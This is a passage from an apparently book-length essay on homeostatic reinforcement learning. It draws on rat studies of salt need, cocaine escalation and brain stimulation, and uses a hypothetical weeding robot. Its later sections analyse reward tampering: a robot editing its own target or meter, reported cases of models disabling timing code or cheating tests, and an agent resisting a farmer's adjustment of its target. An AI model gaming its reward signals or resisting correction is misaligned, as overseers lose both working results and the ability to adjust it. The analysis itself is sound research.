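In the salt experiment, the rats' bodies changed but their surroundings didn't. The lever still predicted salt, and an evolved need gave salt the right value in a state the rats had never experienced. In the heroin experiment, the surroundings changed. The standard, the rats' need to breathe, was the same in both rooms, but they had learned to prepare for the drug using cues that no longer predicted it correctly, so their preparation transferred only partly. Neither experiment involved anyone else's interests.

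The rats at the lever also relied on having learned that the lever predicted salt, which helped them only because it was still true. If Robinson and Berridge had secretly swapped the salt and sugar levers before the test, the salt-depleted rats would presumably have rushed to the lever that now predicted sugar. They would have looked for the salt they needed in the wrong place, like the hungry agent that went to the wrong end of the corridor.

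## How set-points shift and internal signals are gamed

The salt-depleted rats registered their need correctly and could be wrong only about where to find salt. With the sweetener, the mistake was about its effect on the body. But an agent that knows where everything is and how everything affects its body can still fail if its sensor measures its internal state inaccurately, its set-point moves, or the relative weights of its needs change.

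### Three faults in the weeding robot

Suppose the weeding robot learns from its energy meter, and the meter starts to read 30 too high. At a true energy of 40, the meter shows the target of 70, so the drive is 0 and the robot stops eating. The robot still learns the right value for a berry, because a constant error cancels out when it compares two readings. But it now keeps its energy at around 40, which leaves it much less in reserve. If the meter sticks at 70, the drive stays at 0 even as the robot runs out of energy. Rewarding the actual change in energy was a way to avoid relying on bad estimates, but in practice the robot measures that change with the same faulty meter.

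Now suppose the meter is accurate, but the target drifts from 70 to 90. At an energy of 70, eating a berry used to earn the robot −20 and now earns +20. The robot eats more and weeds less, which is correct behavior for the new target. Someone who saw only how much it ate couldn't tell this fault from a meter that reads 20 too low.

In the third fault, both meters are accurate and neither target has moved, but the robot gives one need too much weight. Suppose it also needs water to cool its motor. Between choices, it loses 5 units of energy and 10 of water. A berry restores 20 units of energy, a drink fills the water tank, and the robot takes whichever brings the larger immediate reward. If both needs count equally, it usually drinks, and eats when it is about 20 units short of energy. If the weight on water triples, a drink is always worth at least 30 and a berry at most 20, so the robot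 drinks every time. Starting from 70 units of energy, it runs out after 14 choices.

### Rats that took more and more cocaine

The best-studied candidate for a moving set-point comes from addiction research. In 1998 Serge Ahmed and George Koob trained rats to press a lever for cocaine infusions in daily one-hour sessions. According to *Escalation of cocaine intake with extended access in rats* (Beckmann, Gipson and colleagues, 2012), once the rats' intake was stable, Ahmed and Koob gave one group six hours a day and kept the other at one hour, for another 21 sessions. Intake stayed the same in the one-hour group but kept rising in the six-hour group.

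In *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation*, Ahmed and Koob (1999) compared rats given six hours of daily access to cocaine with rats given less. Intake in the first hour is the fairer comparison, because the six-hour rats had more time to take the drug overall. Even in that hour, their intake climbed to 200% above that of the other rats. When the researchers varied the dose, the six-hour rats took nearly twice as much cocaine as the others across the range. After their access was cut to one hour a day, their intake fell only slowly and was still elevated two months later.

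Koob and Le Moal (2001), in *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis*, interpret the escalated drug intake in rats as a change in the set-point for reward. In these rats, the whole curve of intake against dose moved up. Simple tolerance or sensitization would have shifted the curve sideways, because a rat would need a larger dose (tolerance) or a smaller one (sensitization) to get the same effect.

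Koob and Le Moal explain the shift by allostasis, which they define as achieving stability through change. A drug's pleasant effect sets off an opposing process that builds slowly and outlasts the drug. Suppose each dose leaves behind 10 units of low mood. If nine-tenths of this fades before the next dose, the leftover never exceeds about 1 unit. If only half fades, the leftover is 5 units before the second dose, 7.5 before the third, and gradually approaches 10. The animal then starts each dose in a lower mood than it did at first, and needs the drug to reach the mood it used to have without it. Koob and Le Moal add that the opposing process itself grows with repetition, and that the brain's stress systems contribute to it. They call the lasting deviation an allostatic state, and the accumulating strain on the brain and body allostatic load.

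Some of the evidence comes from rats that press a lever for a weak electric current to the brain. The smallest current a rat will work for is its reward threshold, and a higher threshold suggests that the reward system has become less responsive. Koob and Le Moal report that thresholds rise during withdrawal from cocaine, opiates, alcohol and nicotine. According to *The dark side of emotion*, a later review, they also rose from session to session in rats with six-hour access to cocaine, but not in rats with one-hour access. The rise came before the increase in cocaine intake and correlated closely with it, as one would expect if a less responsive reward system drives the increase.

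### A model in which the drug moves the target

Koob and Le Moal gave a verbal account, and Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) put a similar idea into equations in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* by adding a moving set-point to drive-reduction reward. In their model, cocaine quickly raises an internal variable, probably something close to dopamine's effect on certain neurons, and this is rewarding as long as the variable is below its set-point. Each infusion also raises the set-point slightly, and it falls back during time without the drug.

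A simplified version of the model shows why session length matters. Suppose the set-point rises by 1 unit for every hour of access and falls by a seventh of a unit for every hour without. With one hour of access a day, the set-point rises 1 unit and has time to fall more than 3, so it is back to normal before the next session. At three hours, the rise and fall are equal. At six hours, the set-point rises 6 units, falls about 2.6, and starts the next day 3.4 units higher. The full model also has a critical length of three hours. Experiments with rats had already found that sessions below a certain length don't produce escalation.

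Maintaining a higher set-point also takes more cocaine, because the body clears the drug faster when there is more of it. If the body clears a tenth of the drug every few minutes, holding a level of 50 takes 5 units in that time, and holding 100 takes 10.

The model also accounts for some of the compulsiveness of addiction. When Ahmed paired infusions with electric shocks, both groups of rats soon cut down. After the shocks ended, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within a 45-minute session, while the one-hour rats were still taking less three sessions later. Suppose the drive is the square of the gap, a dose closes 10 units of the gap, and the rat expects a shock with a value of −500. If the set-point is 20 units above the drug-free state, the first dose reduces the drive by 400 − 100 = 300, which is less than 500, so the rat leaves the lever alone. If the set-point is 40 units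 above, the first dose reduces the drive by 1,600 − 900 = 700, so the rat presses and discovers that the shocks have stopped. Moving one set-point changes how the rat's needs rank against each other, even though its dislike of shocks and the weights on its needs stay the same.

Keramati and colleagues tested a less obvious prediction on 21 rats, that a rat whose dose is cut without warning will take several doses in quick succession. Suppose the set-point is 70 and a dose adds 20 units. The best time to take a dose is when the level has fallen to 60, so that it swings between 60 and 80. If the dose then shrinks to an eighth, the rat will still wait until 60, but one dose will raise the level only to 62.5, so it will quickly take more to catch up. Earlier models don't predict this burst, because they had animals respond as soon as the level touched the set-point, which leaves no shortfall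 to make up. When the researchers cut the dose from 1 mg to 0.125 mg halfway through a two-hour session, the first two gaps between infusions after the cut were shorter than the later ones, as predicted.

This is good evidence that the rats regulate around some level, but it doesn't show that six-hour access raises that level. The model also requires every animal that takes up cocaine to have a deficit before its first dose, since otherwise the drug would have no value to it. Most laboratory rats will learn to take cocaine, so most would have to be in deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages cause this deficit, and point to the "Rat Park" experiment, in which rats living together in a large, stimulating enclosure drank much less morphine than rats kept alone. They admit that the only current measure of the deficit is the drug-taking it is supposed to explain.

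Judging an agent's values by its behaviour could miss a raised set-point. In the simulations, agents learned to stop pressing a lever after ten days in which it no longer delivered cocaine, but their set-point stayed high. The model therefore predicts that rats treated this way will return to their escalated intake within one six-hour session once the lever works again.

### Other explanations of escalation

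Beckmann and colleagues suspected that escalation was ordinary learning. They gave the same rats one-hour and six-hour sessions on alternate days, and the state of the chamber's light signaled the session length. Over 14 sessions of each length, intake rose in the six-hour sessions, even within the first hour, and stayed flat in the one-hour sessions. Rats on the same schedule without the signal didn't increase their intake in either kind of session. Rats that had trained with ten minutes' access and then moved up to an hour also escalated, although an hour is supposed to be too short for escalation.

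Each alternating condition had only six or seven rats, but a single raised set-point does not easily explain the result, because the rats should have carried it into both kinds of session. A defender could say that the set-point itself depends on learned cues, much as heroin tolerance does. That would preserve the set-point account but somewhat weaken the argument from bodily needs, because how much the rat needed would then depend on a cue such as a lamp.

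Another theory holds that repeated use makes drug cues more and more attractive, whether or not the drug is still enjoyable. Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, filmed 37 rats in the 15 minutes before the levers came out. Rats that moved more and visited the lever's location more often during the early two-hour sessions went on to take more cocaine in the first two weeks of six-hour sessions. By the third week, the others had caught up. Whether a rat had become more or less excitable after a fixed dose of cocaine made no difference to how much it took.

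This doesn't refute the set-point account, since that measure of tolerance was how far the rats ran, not how rewarding they found the drug. A rat with a raised set-point would also be restless before a session, because it would be further from its target. But Ramborger and colleagues found that the rats were more active after two or three days off. In Keramati and colleagues' model, the set-point falls during abstinence, so the rats' need should have been slightly smaller after a weekend. Ramborger and colleagues acknowledge that allostatic load may contribute, along with habit and a craving that grows during abstinence.

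Habit alone seems unlikely to explain escalated drug use. Keramati and colleagues point out that a purely habitual rat would keep pressing the lever well past its target drug level, then stay away long after the level had fallen below it. Real rats space their infusions regularly, even after escalation. Alternatives can also still reduce drug use after the need has risen. *Supply of a nondrug substitute reduces escalated heroin consumption* reports that rats with six-hour access to heroin were less deterred when the drug required more lever presses, but that giving them four free food pellets cut their heroin consumption.

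The escalation is well established, and a set-point that rises with use could plausibly explain at least part of it. If that explanation is right, each infusion brings the rat closer to its set-point but also raises the set-point, so an agent can lose its original standard simply by pursuing its current target.

### Whether body weight has a set-point

Researchers disagree about whether body weight has a set-point at all. On the set-point view, as Bich and Menatti explain it, fat produces signals such as the hormone leptin. The brain compares these signals with a target, and a mismatch changes how much a person eats or how much energy they use. The alternative is that weight settles wherever energy intake and expenditure happen to balance.

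Suppose someone eats 2,400 calories a day and burns 30 per kilogram of body weight. Their weight will settle at 80 kg, because 80 × 30 = 2,400. If an illness takes them down to 70 kg, they burn only 2,100, and on the same diet the daily surplus of 300 gradually returns them to 80 kg without the body defending a target. If richer food then raises their intake to 2,700 calories, they settle at 90 kg. With a set-point of 80 kg and a strong enough correction, they would instead lose their appetite until they were back at 80 kg.

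The spread of obesity is hard to explain if the body has a fixed set-point for weight. Bich and Menatti cite Speakman and colleagues, who observed that if the set-point varies with social class, marriage and watching television, then it isn't "set". The set-point could move, but if it follows every change in weight, it explains no more than the view that weight settles where energy intake and expenditure balance. The two views can be combined if the body lets weight drift within a range and actively corrects large departures from it.

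The dispute does not matter much for generalization. Whether a person's weight settles at a new level or their set-point moves there, a change in their surroundings causes it. The argument from bodily needs requires the body to keep a constant target weight in a new food environment, and it does not do so on either account.

### Set-points that ought to move

A fixed set-point isn't always desirable. Bich and Menatti give the example of hibernating mammals, which let their body temperature fall steeply and raise it again from time to time. An animal that kept its summer temperature all winter could use up its fat before spring. Fever raises body temperature, which makes the body less hospitable to an infection. On this view, health is an ability to change in response to conditions, and animals' internal states look constant partly because researchers tend to study them in unchanging laboratories.

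An agent that plans ahead could do some of this without moving its set-point. Yoshida and colleagues treat fever as a larger deviation now that reduces the total deviation over time. Suppose an infection keeps some immune variable 5 units out of range for ten days at normal temperature, but for only four days if body temperature runs 2 units high. The deviations add up to 50 without the fever and 28 with it, so an agent that minimizes total deviation would choose the fever. But it would have to know what fever does, whereas an animal whose set-point rises automatically only has to feel cold and seek warmth.

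Adjustment can also hide a problem. Bich and Menatti describe how, early in type 2 diabetes, the body produces more insulin to make up for its weakening response to it, so blood glucose stays in an apparently normal range and the diagnosis comes late. A designer who monitored only a robot's regulated variables could miss the same kind of strain.

Raising the weeding robot's target to 85 before a week without berries is sensible, and letting it drift to 90 is a fault, but the robot's memory holds only a larger number in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the change keeps the robot working and whether it gets the weeding done. A designer could limit the damage by keeping the target between, say, 60 and 85. Keramati and colleagues put similar bounds on the set-point in their model, on the grounds that no biological variable can rise forever. The range would then be the robot's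 fixed standard, and somebody would have to choose one that still made sense in unforeseen conditions.

### Rats that pressed for brain stimulation

An agent whose set-point moves is still regulating something, but electrical stimulation can bypass regulation altogether. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave them a lever that delivered a brief current. When the electrode was in certain places, including the septal area, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly. One pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours and almost stopped when the experimenters turned the current off. The current didn't feed the rats, warm them or relieve any shortage that anyone could identify.

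In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy made rats choose between brain stimulation and food. The rats could get food for only one hour a day, by pressing a lever. The researchers then added a second lever that delivered brain stimulation during the same hour. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to survive. Rats with electrodes in the septal area still ate enough.

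An animal can have a working body, a desperate need and food within reach, and still neglect the food. The result depended on where the electrode was. The schedule also made neglecting food unusually dangerous, because a rat that missed its feeding hour couldn't eat later. Rats with food available all day might have pressed the lever just as eagerly without starving. Still, the experiment gave rats something their evolution hadn't prepared them for, a lever connected to their own brains, and it is direct evidence against the idea that a pressing need will always reassert itself.

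Whether cocaine games the system in the same way depends on what the brain is regulating. If dopamine's effects matter only as a sign that other needs are being met, the drug is a false signal. In Keramati and colleagues' model, those effects are close to the regulated variable itself, so the drug meets a real need, though meeting it doesn't benefit the animal.

### Agents that edit their own drive

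Reward tampering means changing the reward signal, its sensor or its target instead of the state the signal was meant to track. A software agent may not need an electrode for this, because its set-point and sensor readings are numbers in memory.

Suppose the weeding robot has an energy of 30, so its drive is 40. It can find and eat two berries, which raises its energy to 70 and earns a total reward of 40. If it can write to its own memory, it can instead change the target to 30 or make the meter read 70. Either edit brings the drive to 0 and earns the same 40 at once. The robot can repeat the edit as its energy falls, keeping its drive at 0 until it stops working. The theorem that links reward to deviation doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the drive as the agent computes it, and no policy can achieve a deviation below zero.

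The robot earns no more than 40 in this way because the reward includes the fall in drive that the edit causes. The problem would be worse if designers ignored changes of target and based the reward only on how berries and work change the drive under the current target. At an energy of 50, the robot could set its target to 70 and eat a berry for +20, then set the target to 50 and run its energy back down for another +20. It could repeat this forever, and would collect more reward the faster it wasted energy.

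Reward can reinforce such an edit only after the agent has tried it, but trained models do find comparable shortcuts. In June 2025, the evaluation group METR described a case in which OpenAI's o3, asked to write a faster program, found and returned the answer the scoring software had already computed. It also disabled part of the timing code to make the measurement wrong. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests, for instance by making the test software quit early and report success, also became more likely to sabotage AI safety research. Gray Swan's 2026 tests suggest that the newest models exploit such flaws only occasionally. These cases show that training can produce tampering, but they don't show how often a homeostatic agent would tamper, because none of the models had homeostatic needs.

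Whether the agent favors editing its own target depends on how it evaluates plans. If it predicts its future drive signal, the edit scores well, but if it predicts its future energy and compares that with its present target of 70, the edit scores badly because it leads to an energy of 0. An agent of the second kind has no reason to deceive itself, provided its model of the world distinguishes energy from the meter's reading. However, it also has a reason to resist useful adjustments. Storing energy up to 85 would put the robot 15 units above its present target, so it may resist when the farmer tries to raise the target before a drought. It would accept the change only if it also foresaw how far its energy would otherwise fall.

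### Whether vulnerability prevents self-deception

Proponents reply that if an agent's functioning really depends on the variable, deceiving itself about that variable will harm it. A robot that sets its energy meter to 70 and stops eating will still run out of energy. Zare, and Man and colleagues, insist on this difference between a real need and a mere label.

The harm is real, but it doesn't necessarily affect the part of the agent that learns. The robot's drive is 0 while its battery empties, so it receives no negative reward that could teach it to stop. Once the battery is flat, the robot can no longer learn. A penalty for dying would help only if the robot correctly predicted that the edit would lead to its death.

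Gradual damage strengthens the reply. If the robot's motors weakened and its camera blurred as its energy fell, as Christov-Moore and colleagues recommend, it would still have signs of trouble after editing its energy meter. But it would act on those signs only if they also counted toward its drive and it couldn't edit them. If they are stored in the same memory as the energy reading, it can edit them too. So the protection comes largely from keeping the sensors and targets out of the agent's reach, which would help an agent with an external reward just as much.

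Deaths can still correct the design over generations, even though they don't correct any individual robot. If 20 out of 100 robots tend to edit their meters, and the farmer builds next year's robots by copying the survivors, the tendency will become rarer. But this selection removes only the kinds of tampering that were possible and fatal while it was happening. Rats went through a very long process of this kind and are as vulnerable as any robot, yet some chose the current over food.

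In practice, the farmer is unlikely to let valuable machines die. If he recharges an idle robot every evening when its battery is flat, the robot can spend its days at a drive of 0 with almost no consequences for itself, while the weeds grow. If it keeps learning, it has no reason to stop. Selection won't remove the behavior either if the farmer replaces broken robots with fresh copies of the same software. He could rescue only the robots that ran down without gaming their signals, but he would have to find out which ones those were, and he would then be rewarding and punishing them from outside.
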